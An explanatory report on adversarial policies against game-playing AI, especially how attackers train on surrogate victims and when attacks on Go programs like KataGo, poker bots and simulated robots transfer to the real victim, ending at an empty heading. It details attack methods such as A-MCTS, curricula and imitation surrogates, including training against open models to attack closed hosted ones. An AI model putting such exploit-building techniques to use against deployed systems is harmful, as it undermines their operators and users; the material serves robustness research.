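# Surrogate victims in adversarial training: when an attack or a guarantee carries over to the real victim

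## Attackers, victims and surrogates

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that one agent, the attacker, learns in order to make another agent, the victim, do badly. Researchers have trained attackers against poker programs, Go programs, simulated robots and language models, partly to find weaknesses before others do and partly to train more robust agents. An attacker learns by playing a great many games, but the real victim is often unavailable for practice. The attacker then uses a surrogate, a policy that stands in for the real victim while the attacker trains or plans its moves. The surrogate may be a copy of the victim, an older version, a simplified model, an imitation built from records of play, or a different system. Whether the attack then works on the real victim depends on what the attacker learned.

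### The game

The usual model is a two-player Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step the game is in some state s, such as the stones on a Go board or the position of every joint in two robots. The attacker picks an action a, the victim picks an action b, and the rules fix the probability T(s′ | s, a, b) that the next state will be s′. Each player also receives a reward at each step and tries to maximize its total, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The victim's policy ν picks action b in state s with probability ν(b | s).

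Most work on trained attackers uses zero-sum games, in which the victim loses whatever the attacker gains. This choice is sensible because agents trained in games where both sides can gain may learn to cooperate, and an attacker can exploit that willingness. A victim trained in a zero-sum game has had no reason to trust its opponent, so it should be harder to exploit, as *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) points out.

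*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard demonstration. In one of its simulated games, the victim is a humanoid robot that tries to run past another to a finish line. A normal blocker stops the runner in 47% of games, while the trained attacker stops it in 86%. The attacker never stands up. It falls into a contorted heap, and the runner loses control of its legs, despite having trained for hundreds of millions of timesteps against ordinary opponents. The attacker needed less than 3% as much training as the runner.

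### A fixed victim is part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues assume that the victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker trains. This is realistic for many deployed systems. In safety-critical work, engineers validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

The assumption also makes the problem much simpler. If ν never changes, the attacker can treat the victim's choices as one more source of chance, like dice. Averaging over the victim's possible actions b gives a new set of transition probabilities that depend only on the state and the attacker's own action:

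Tν(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b.

The same averaging turns the attacker's reward into a function Rν(s, a). *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives both averages. The result is a Markov decision process, with one decision-maker, one set of dynamics and one reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies to it. The attacker has to learn by trial and error because Tν depends on the victim's policy, which the attacker doesn't know even if it knows the rules T perfectly.

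The reduction requires the victim to stay fixed. If the victim keeps learning, the dynamics the attacker faces change over time, and the attacker is no longer solving one stable problem. The game does not have to be zero-sum, and *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses the reduction without that assumption. The players do not need full information either. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves a version for games between teams in which the players see only part of the state. The victim can also have memory, provided that the contents of its memory count as part of the state.

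Surrogates cause problems because the transition probabilities Tν depend on the victim's policy ν. Replacing ν with another policy changes these probabilities, even though the rules of the game stay the same. An attacker trained on a surrogate has therefore learned to act in the surrogate's environment, and it faces a different one when it plays the real victim. How different depends on where the two policies disagree and on whether play ever reaches those states.

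Gleave and colleagues, for example, took the runner that lost 86% of its games to the attacker and blinded it to its opponent by feeding it a constant in place of the opponent's position. With the same network, rules and attacker, the blinded runner won 99% of its games. Blinding removed the one response that the attack relied on, but it did not make the runner stronger in general, since the runner did worse against a normal blocker.

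### Best response, value and exploitability

Let u(α, ν) be the average score of attacker policy α against victim policy ν. The attacker's single-agent problem is to find a policy α that maximizes u(α, ν) for a fixed ν. In game theory, such a policy is called a best response to ν. It may score poorly against any other victim.

The natural benchmark is the score a player can guarantee without knowing the opponent. If the attacker must choose its policy first and the victim then replies in the most damaging way, the attacker can guarantee at most the maximum over α of the minimum over ν of u(α, ν). If the victim must commit first, the lowest score it can hold the attacker to is the minimum over ν of the maximum over α of u(α, ν). Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Rutgers' *Von Neumann Minimax Theorem* states for any finite table of payoffs, implies that these two scores are equal if the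 players may randomise. This shared score is the value of the game, v.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, observed that in two-player zero-sum games the equilibria are exactly the pairs of "good strategies" from von Neumann's theory. So a player that follows its half of an equilibrium gets, on average, at least its side of the game's value against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in general outside zero-sum games.

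Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. For a victim ν it is

exploitability(ν) = (maximum over α of u(α, ν)) − v,

which is the definition for a single policy in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023). An equilibrium policy has exploitability zero. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use a closely related figure, the average over both seats at the table, and one of their results shows how much a best response can add to sound play. They trained a policy for Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, with a common reinforcement learning method. A near-equilibrium opponent beat that policy by 0.72 a game. A best response would have beaten it by about 2.4. The attacker who gives up the safety of equilibrium play is after that difference.

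Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, because that requires searching the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, at the edge of what is feasible. They estimate that no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 and Go about 10^170. The practical substitute is to train an attacker. Its score minus the value of the game is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so the victim loses at least this much to some opponent, and perhaps much more. In small games, the bound can be compared with the exact figure. In Leduc poker, against a player that acts at random, Timbers and colleagues' attackers recovered 99.6% of the exact figure when they stored every situation in a table and 86% when they used a neural network. In a cut-down version of no-limit hold'em, against a player that always calls, they recovered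 only 69%.

An attacker's score in training is a lower bound on the exploitability of the policy it trained against. If that policy was a surrogate, the score does not establish anything about the real victim until the attacker has played that victim. Zero-shot transfer means that an attack succeeds against a victim it never trained on, with no further training.

### Access, and why attackers need surrogates

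Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

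The literature on games uses these words less strictly. Gleave and colleagues let the attacker sample as many of the victim's actions as it likes without seeing the weights, and they call this black-box access. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* calls much the same arrangement grey-box. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, also use the term grey-box, but their attacker can run the victim's network on any position it chooses, which is considerably more access than watching it play. For this report, the label matters less than whether the attacker can play the actual victim as often as training requires, which it can in all three set-ups.

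When an attacker cannot train against the real victim, the usual reason is that the victim is a closed system. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for 20 million timesteps, and a company that hosts its model and limits or logs what users do with it is unlikely to let a stranger run that many. The attacker can instead train against a system it can run freely, then try the resulting attack on the real victim. NIST describes the same approach for classifiers, where an attacker trains a substitute model, develops a white-box attack on it and uses that attack on the target. It mentions researchers who got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint with the help of a "shadow" model they built. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn on an open-source system and then attack a closed one.

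Building a surrogate also requires information. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attackers that tamper with what agents observe rather than play against them, but the same information requirements apply here. Training a surrogate from scratch requires access to the environment in which the victim learned. Training one by imitation requires records of what the victim saw together with what it did.

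An attacker with access to the real victim may still need a surrogate, because simulating the victim can take too much compute. Strong Go programs search ahead, examining many positions before each move; the number of positions examined is called the program's visits. An attacker that also searches ahead must predict the victim's replies at every step of its own search. Simulating the victim in full would mean repeating the victim's search for each of these replies, which multiplies the attacker's compute by the victim's visits. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly had the attacker predict replies with the victim's network alone, without search. This surrogate is weaker than the real victim, which the attacker still played against in its training games.

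An attacker can also end up using a surrogate without choosing to, because developers retrain and patch their systems. They sometimes do this in response to a published attack, as the developers of the Go program KataGo did. The version the attacker trained against then becomes a surrogate for the updated one.

### An example in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has a single state and three actions, so the whole problem fits in a small table. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The value of the game is 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes.

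Suppose the surrogate plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An attacker that always plays paper beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time and otherwise draws, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a game. No other strategy does better, so training will settle on paper. But if the real victim plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, paper wins a quarter of the games and loses half, so it averages −0.25.

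| Attacker plays | Score against the surrogate | Score against the real victim |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

Uniform play averages 0 against both, and against any other opponent. Paper is the better choice if the surrogate matches the victim, but the worst choice in the table if the victim is the other one.

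The two victims have exactly the same exploitability, 0.25, so the surrogate gives the right estimate of how exploitable the real victim is. Using the attack against the real victim would still have lost money. A surrogate can be as strong as the real victim, and able to lose as much, but have different weaknesses.

An attacker that knew only that it faced one of these two victims could play paper a third of the time and rock the rest of the time, earning about +0.08 against either. The gain over uniform play comes entirely from knowing that the victim is one of these two.

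An attacker would build such a surrogate by counting moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 games. If these frequencies are used as the model, scissors is the best response and should earn 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35 a game. But accurate counts can still mislead. An opponent who rotates strictly through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so an attacker using this model would find nothing to exploit, while a player who noticed the order would win every game.

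### The defender's side

The same mismatch arises in reverse when a defender trains against attackers unlike those it will meet. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the attacker that had beaten it, which cut that attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then trained fresh attackers against the retrained runner. These won at least as often as the first attacker had before the retraining, now by tripping the runner up.

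A defender that tests only against attacks built for an earlier model will overestimate its robustness. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "attack-model mismatch" and measure it on camera-guided robot arms by adding disruptive patches to the camera images. On a set of long tasks, the patches cut the original policy's success rate to 10.0%. A policy with adversarial training succeeded 85.2% of the time against the same patches, but 43.8% of the time after the researchers rebuilt the patches against it. The training therefore improved the success rate under attack by about 34 percentage points, whereas testing with the old patches suggested about 75.

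## How a surrogate is built and used to train an attacker

An attacker can use one surrogate as its opponent in training games and a different one to predict the victim's replies while it plans a move. Wang and colleagues trained the stronger of their attackers against versions of the Go program KataGo that examined up to 131,072 positions per move. When planning its own moves, however, this attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search at all. An inaccurate training opponent changes what the attacker learns, and inaccurate predictions then affect how well it can carry that out.

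### Copies and earlier versions of the victim

The most faithful surrogate is a frozen copy of the victim, because it gives the attacker the victim's true replies, including its mistakes. To train against one, the attacker needs the program itself or unlimited games against it. Wang and colleagues call training on these games victim-play, as opposed to self-play, in which a program plays itself.

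A surrogate can mislead even when it differs only slightly from the victim. Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that stopped it from passing too early, then trained attackers against this altered copy. One attack carried over to the original almost completely, winning all 1,000 games when the original played without search and 97.3% when it used 4,096 visits a move. Another attacker, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up a seki, a local standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The altered program could not pass, so it moved first and lost. This attacker lost to the original, which could pass and so did not share the surrogate's weakness.

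A full-strength copy also makes a poor first opponent. A new attacker starts with a random network and loses every game, so it learns little from the results. Wang and colleagues instead used a curriculum of earlier checkpoints, which are versions of KataGo's network saved during training and published by its developers. Their stronger attacker first faced eleven networks playing without search, from a small early one to the latest, and moved on each time it won more than half its games. They then raised the latest network's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, and the attacker had to win 75% of its games at these steps. KataGo's training method also helped because it trains the attacker's network to predict other things, such as who will own each point on the board, and the network can learn these as well from a loss as from a win.

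Each checkpoint in such a curriculum is a surrogate for the next, sometimes a poor one. An attack that worked on the earliest network did not carry over well to the later ones. The attacker can also lose the ability to beat earlier checkpoints. For much of its training, one attacker beat both the first and last networks of its curriculum more than 90% of the time, but its win rate against the first later fell to around 22%. This loss doesn't matter if the last network is the target.

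Most of the compute goes to the curriculum. Training the stronger attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of what it took to train KataGo, although the attacker played less than 2% as many games. Games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of compute because the victim's search has to be run as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used the same method on versions of KataGo with added defences, and usually skipped the early stages by starting from an attacker that already beat an older version.

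### The Go attack step by step

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore continuations before KataGo moves. Wang and colleagues kept this design for the attacker, with a much smaller network, and changed how it trains and how it searches. Training repeats four steps:

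1. The attacker plays whole games against the frozen victim, which chooses its moves in its normal way.
2. On each of its own turns, the attacker runs a tree search of 600 visits and picks a move, favouring those it explored most.
3. It keeps training data from its own turns only. Data from the victim's turns would teach it to copy the victim.
4. Its network trains to predict the moves its search preferred and the result of the game. The updated network then plays the next games.

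The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet, which it adds. Where the attacker is to move, at a position x, the walk takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average winning estimate over the positions already explored after c, P(c) is the probability that the attacker's network gives to c, S is the number of explored positions below a point in the tree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high winning estimates so far, while the second favours moves that have a high probability under the network and have barely been explored.

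Where the victim is to move, an ordinary search would mirror this rule and pick the reply that the attacker's own network rates worst for the attacker. Wang and colleagues' search, adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), instead samples the reply from the probabilities that the victim's network gives. This lets the attacker plan traps that a good player would avoid. An ordinary search gives such a trap no value because it picks the reply that avoids it. If the victim's network usually plays into the trap, sampled replies lead the search to the winning positions that follow, and V rises for the move that sets the trap.

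When the attacker computes V and S, it also leaves out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. Its network never trained on the victim's turns, so its estimates there would probably be unreliable.

### Four models of the victim's replies

Sampling from the victim's bare network is the cheapest way to predict its moves. Wang and colleagues describe three more accurate ones.

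| Variant | Prediction of the victim's move | Remaining error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Sampled from the victim's network | Ignores the victim's search and its averaging over board symmetries | One network evaluation per simulated reply |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, averaged over rotated and reflected boards | Ignores the victim's search | Up to 8 times as much to simulate the victim |
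| A-MCTS-R | The victim's whole search, run afresh for each simulated reply | Only the randomness in the victim's choice | Multiplied by the victim's visits |
| A-MCTS-VM | A copy of the victim's network, retrained on its games against the attacker | Whatever the retrained copy fails to learn | As for S, plus the training of a second network |

S++ averages over board symmetries, as KataGo does by default, because a rotated Go position is equivalent to the original. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, S++ did no better than S.

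The recursive variant, R, usually takes too much compute to be practical. With 600 visits for the attacker and 4,096 for the victim, each attacker move would require about 2.5 million simulated victim visits.

VM is a proposal that Wang and colleagues did not test. It would learn the moves that the searching victim plays in the odd positions the attack creates, and it would still need only one network evaluation per reply. But starting from a copy of the victim's network requires the victim's weights, which the attacker in their experiments does not have. Starting from a random network would avoid that, but would require a very large number of games to learn from.

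### What a wrong model costs

Wang and colleagues' weaker attacker, which trained only against KataGo without search, provides the cleanest measurement of surrogate error. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and this attacker wins by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker is ahead under the scoring rules in use. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training, it beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games.

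Wang and colleagues then gave the victim 8 visits of search per move. The attacker kept the same network and used 200 visits per move. When its search modelled the victim without search (A-MCTS-S), it won 15.3% of games. When it also modelled the victim's search (A-MCTS-R), it won 87.8%. Modelling the search takes more compute, but compute alone does not explain the difference, because giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not raise its win rate. Most of the drop in the attacker's win rate at 8 visits came from bad predictions during planning, and the victim still had the weakness.

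A possible reason is that a victim that looks even a move or two ahead can detect that if it passes, the attacker will pass too and win. It will then sometimes play on where its bare network would have passed, while a planner that samples from the bare network still predicts a pass. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

At 16 visits the attacker won 8% of games even with the accurate model, and at 32 or more it could not exploit the victim. Accurate predictions can help a planner see that an attack will fail, but they do not supply a new one. The attacker's network had also learned its move preferences and win estimates from games against a victim without search, and better planning does not retrain it. The low win rate could therefore mean that the victim no longer had the weakness, or that the attacker had not learned to reach it against a victim that searches. Only further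 training against the searching victim could distinguish these explanations.

The stronger attacker, called the cyclic attacker, wins by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the whole group. It won 95.7% of games against the altered KataGo at 4,096 visits using A-MCTS-S, which ignores the victim's search. A-MCTS-R did no better against victims with up to 128 visits. Wang and colleagues did not test higher visit counts because of the compute required.

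The planner's model can still matter after the attacker has trained against a searching victim. Changing the model made little difference to the cyclic attacker in this range, partly because it already did so well with A-MCTS-S that there was almost nothing left to gain. An earlier version of the attacker, whose curriculum had stopped at 256 visits, did benefit from a change of model, winning all its test games with A-MCTS-R and fewer with A-MCTS-S++.

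Simulating more of the victim's search also helped the finished attacker in positions from games it had lost. In 50 games against a victim with a million visits, the attacker lost nine, five of them after holding a winning position. Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R, varying how much of the victim's search it simulated. It found the right move in two positions with ten simulated visits, in three with 100 and in all five with 100,000. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits to the attacker's own computation per move, which is small compared with the victim's million. These positions were hand-picked, but whole games showed a similar trend. A less trained version of the attacker tended to win more against a victim with 8,192 visits as it simulated more of the victim's search, although the rise was uneven and each setting had only 48 games.

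Training against the searching victim probably still explains some of the contrast. The cyclic attacker learned to estimate its chance of winning from games in which the victim searched, so its estimate could be low for a plan that worked only on the bare network, even when the sampled replies made the plan look good. The contrast also depends on the weakness being attacked. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups even after a great deal of search. In five positions where it had gone wrong with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. The bare network and the full program both blunder in such positions, so a model of the victim that leaves out search loses little accuracy. The same model is badly wrong about the passing mistake, which a few visits are enough to correct.

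An attacker can still win some games without planning. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won 81% of games against a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training and used 512 visits. The attacker still won 13% when it played from its network alone, without tree search. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the victim model, because switching off the search also removes the attacker's look-ahead.

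### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. They train attackers, which they call approximate best responses, and estimate exploitability from their scores. Their search also takes the victim's simulated moves from the victim's own policy. If the victim is too slow to query during the search, they suggest training a network to approximate it. An attacker trained with this approximation will be weaker, but its score against the real victim is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

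Their Go experiments used this kind of shortcut. The victim was AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, playing with 800 simulations a move (its equivalent of visits), and the attacker's search predicted its moves from its network alone. The attacker won roughly 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another. Timbers and colleagues then used a curriculum that raised the victim's simulations from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, with each stage continuing from the network of the last. They report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Even 65% is a large improvement. The attacker's search used the same search-free model of the victim throughout, so the improvement came from better training opponents, perhaps along with longer training overall.

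In poker the surrogate has a second job, because the attacker cannot see the victim's cards. Timbers and colleagues' search works out a probability for each hand that the victim could hold, using Bayes' rule:

P(hand | play so far) ∝ P(hand) × P(victim plays this way with that hand).

The last factor comes from the victim's policy, so an attacker with a wrong model of the victim would misjudge what the victim is holding as well as what it will do next. Timbers and colleagues avoided this by using the victim's actual policy, but one of their victims was itself a best-effort reproduction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The reproduction was built from data files that Slumbot's author supplied. Their attacker won about 1.26 big blinds a hand against it (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Strictly, the lower bound applies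 to the reproduction.

### Surrogates learned by imitation

An attacker that cannot run the victim's policy while planning can learn a model of the victim from records of its past actions. A simple model of a poker opponent counts how often the opponent makes each move. Larger models are neural networks trained to predict the victim's action from the game state.

*BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) compared training with a learned model of the victim to training with the true one. Each agent trained for 48 hours to beat fixed opponents at Connect4. During search, it predicted the opponent's moves using the opponent's true policy, a model learned during training, or, as in self-play, its own network. An agent with the true policy had a 77% chance of reaching a higher win rate than one with a learned model. An agent with a learned model had a 90% chance of reaching a higher win rate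 than one that used its own network.

Some of the learned models were trained on the opponent's full move probabilities, and others only on the moves it made. Training on full probabilities gave more accurate predictions, but the agents whose search used these models did not win detectably more often. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a hint that more accuracy stops helping beyond a certain level. The evidence is weak because each comparison used six training runs per side and could easily have missed a modest difference.

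They also use the model more cautiously than Wang and colleagues do. In *BRExIt*, the predicted probabilities only determine which replies the search looks at first. As the search continues, it can shift to replies that are better for the opponent. Hernandez and colleagues considered treating the model as part of the environment and sampling replies from it, as A-MCTS-S does, but rejected this because the resulting responses would be brittle, especially when the model is imperfect. Their approach has a drawback for an attacker, because with enough search it ends up planning against a perfect opponent, which does not make the blunders that the Go attacks rely on.

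In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, the attacker trains against the real victim in simulated robot contests and uses an imitator to predict the victim's next action. The attacker's policy receives this prediction as input alongside the state of the game, and it trains to maximize the attacker's reward minus the victim's. After each batch of games, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the victim's recorded behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it.

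The imitator learns from the situations the current attacker creates, so its training data shifts as the attacker changes. The paper proves a bound on how much this hurts the imitator's performance. Suppose the attacker's current policy differs from its final one by at most ε in every state, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Then an imitator trained now scores within a constant times √ε of the best possible imitator for the final attacker. As the attacker converges, the imitator's score therefore approaches the best possible. The bound applies to the imitator's training objective and implies nothing directly about how often the attacker wins.

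Records are scarce early in training, so the paper also tests a strengthened imitator, which is trained both to copy the victim and to reduce the attacker's reward. This surrogate deliberately differs from the victim because it is meant to be a tougher opponent. The table compares the attackers' win rates over 1,000 games with those of an earlier method that has a similar objective but no imitator.

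| Game | No imitator | Imitator | Strengthened imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks (Kick And Defend) | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Runner and blocker (You Shall Not Pass) | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Four-legged sumo | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator helped a great deal in humanoid sumo, somewhat in penalty kicks, and not at all in the runner-and-blocker game. Much of the sumo gain came from turning draws into wins. If draws count as successes, the earlier method scored 77% and the attacker with the plain imitator 88%. In four-legged sumo, every trained attacker mostly played for draws. The paper may understate what older methods can do, because it gives Gleave and colleagues' method a 56% win rate in the runner-and-blocker game, where they had reported 86%.

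A further test hid the victim's position from the trained attackers. In humanoid sumo, the earlier method's win rate fell from 36% to 1%, while that of the attacker with a plain imitator fell only from 73% to 69%. The imitator still received observations of the game, so its forecast apparently replaced most of the information the attacker had lost. In penalty kicks, every method had exactly the same win rate with and without the victim's position hidden, so those results add no evidence for this explanation.

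The amount of data needed to imitate a victim depends on the victim. Imitation in the robot contests took tens of millions of steps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need more. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, recorded a few thousand steps from a simple pole-balancing controller and used the imitation to design small disturbances to what the controller observes. With 5,000 recorded steps, about 175 disturbances per 500-step episode also changed the action of one original controller, compared with only about 3 with 1,000 recorded steps.

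### A policy trained independently

The attacker can also practise on a different system that plays the same game. This requires no access to the victim, but the two systems may not share a weakness. Wang and colleagues' cyclic attacker won a few per cent of its games against Go programs it had not trained against, while its search still predicted KataGo's moves.

Wang and colleagues also put their attacker on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and planned as though each human opponent were KataGo without search. It earned a beginner's rank, around 17 kyu. They doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the attack carries over poorly even between versions of KataGo. In these games, neither the training opponent nor the planning model matched the humans it faced. If the victim were another Go program, the attacker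 could plan with replies sampled from that program's network, without being retrained. This would correct only the planning model, so the change in win rate would show how much of the failure came from planning.

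## How errors in the surrogate weaken the attack

If a surrogate matches the victim's move 99% of the time and the victim moves 100 times in a game, the surrogate's errors can reduce an attack's win rate from 100% to little more than a third. The size of the drop depends on the length of the game and on whether the attack relies on the moves that the surrogate gets wrong.

### From policy error to value error

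Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If ν is the real victim's policy and μ is the surrogate's, their distance in state s is

TV(s) = ½ × Σ |ν(b | s) − μ(b | s)|, summed over the actions b.

The distance is 0 if the two policies are identical in that state and 1 if they never choose the same action. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, where the surrogate favoured rock and the victim favoured scissors, the distance is 0.25.

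Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state and the attacker's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. A reward t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The attacker can then score at most 1/(1−γ) in total, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a bound for an attacker with only partial control of an agent, as in a hijacking where the agent follows its normal policy most of the time. If the agent's policy changes by at most ε in every state, the victim's expected score changes by at most 2ε/(1−γ)². Their result keeps the victim fixed, but the proof also covers a finished attack that moves from a surrogate to the real victim, where the attack stays fixed and the victim's policy changes. The proof requires only that one player keeps the same policy, that the other's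 policy changes by at most ε in every state, and that the reward is between 0 and 1, whichever player receives it.

A more direct derivation halves the constant. Imagine the attacker playing two games side by side from the same starting state, one against the surrogate and one against the real victim. As long as both games are in the same state, the surrogate and the victim can use a shared random draw, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. They then agree with probability at least 1 − ε, and whenever they agree, the two games can also move to the same next state. Mathematicians call this device a coupling. The bound follows in three steps, counting time from t = 0:

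1. After t + 1 victim moves, the two games are still identical with probability at least (1−ε)^(t+1).
2. The reward at step t depends only on those moves and on chance, so its average differs between the games by at most 1 − (1−ε)^(t+1).
3. This difference is at most (t+1)ε. Multiplying it by γ^t and adding up all the steps gives ε/(1−γ)².

Liu and colleagues' constant is twice as large because their proof adds up absolute differences in probability without the factor of ½.

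Step 3 is wasteful in long games. With ε = 0.01, the quantity (t+1)ε passes 1 after 100 steps, although the probability that the games have diverged can never exceed 1. Adding up the exact expression from step 2 instead gives

ε / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a general bound that reduces to this formula here. The simulation lemma is a standard result about how errors in a model of an environment affect predicted scores. Lobel and Parr also use a two-state example to show that no smaller bound holds in general. The example is easy to turn into a game in which the attacker scores 1 at each step while the victim stays in a trap. The surrogate never escapes, but the real victim escapes with probability ε at each step, and the attacker scores nothing from then on. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the attack scores 100 against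 the surrogate and about 50 against the victim.

Many games are scored only by their final result, without discounting. If the victim makes 100 moves and the attacker either wins or loses, the win probability changes by at most 1 − (1−ε)^100, by the coupling argument. The table gives the bounds for three levels of disagreement. The middle columns use γ = 0.99, so scores run from 0 to 100.

| Disagreement ε | 2ε/(1−γ)² | ε/(1−γ)² | Exact bound | Change in win probability, 100 victim moves |
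|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 50.3 | 63 points |
| 0.001 | 20 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 points |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 point |

At ε = 0.01, the first two bounds are at least as large as the whole range of scores, so they rule nothing out. Liu and colleagues warn that their bound may be loose when γ is close to 1. Even with the exact bound, an attacker who wants to be sure that the win probability changes by no more than one percentage point needs a surrogate that departs from the victim no more than about once in 10,000 moves, in every state. These are worst cases, and a particular attack may lose far less.

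### The cost of responding to the surrogate

The bounds so far apply to a single attack that moves from one opponent to another. Training on a surrogate also affects which attack the attacker learns. Let G be the largest difference, over all possible attacks, between an attack's score against the surrogate and its score against the victim. Let α₁ be the best response to the surrogate and α₂ the best attack on the real victim. Then:

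- u(α₁, ν) ≥ u(α₁, μ) − G, by the definition of G.
- u(α₁, μ) ≥ u(α₂, μ), because no attack does better than α₁ against the surrogate.
- u(α₂, μ) ≥ u(α₂, ν) − G, again by the definition of G.

Together these give u(α₁, ν) ≥ u(α₂, ν) − 2G, so the attack learned on the surrogate falls short of the best attack by at most twice the value gap. Lobel and Parr show this for any policy that is optimal in an approximate model. If training stops slightly short of a best response to the surrogate, that shortfall adds to the 2G.

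In the rock-paper-scissors example, G is 0.5, because always playing paper scores +0.25 against the surrogate and −0.25 against the victim. Under the bound, the loss could be as high as 1.0 a game. The actual loss is 0.5, since always playing rock would have earned +0.25 against the victim. In the game with 100 victim moves, if the disagreement is 0.1% per state, the learned attack is at most 19 percentage points below the best one. At 1%, the limit is over 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

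An attacker choosing among a few distinct plans can sometimes do better than this, because a plan that leads all the others by more than 2G against the surrogate is also the best of them against the victim.

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, give a more hopeful argument. Let M be the largest payoff and N the number of actions. If every probability in the model of the opponent is off by less than d/(MN), the expected payoff of any reply changes by less than d. They conclude that a best response to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse. This holds, but in a long game the error may have to be extremely small, because treating the whole game as one choice means counting every complete plan of play as an action. For a victim with two options in each of 100 positions, N is 2^100, or about 10^30. Poker researchers have found in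 practice that full best responses to imperfect models can be brittle.

A surrogate can also rank attacks in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if the attacker can vary its action probabilities continuously, the surrogate either ranks all attacks exactly as the real victim does or reverses the order of at least one pair. Its errors cannot be limited to giving equal scores to attacks that differ in reality. The only exception is when the surrogate or the victim gives every attack the same score. The result holds even if the attacker considers only nearly optimal policies.

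Such reversals may be too small to matter. Suppose the surrogate is off by at most δ in every state and the attacker can tolerate reversals of up to d. A reversal counts as larger than d only if the two attacks' scores differ by more than d against both the surrogate and the real victim, in opposite directions. For rewards that do not depend directly on the victim's action, the paper rules out reversals larger than d whenever the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is less than √(d/δ). With δ = 0.01 and d = 1, that limit is about ten steps. At the 100-step horizon used above, the rule would not exclude reversals as large as the whole range of scores.

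### Accuracy on recorded games

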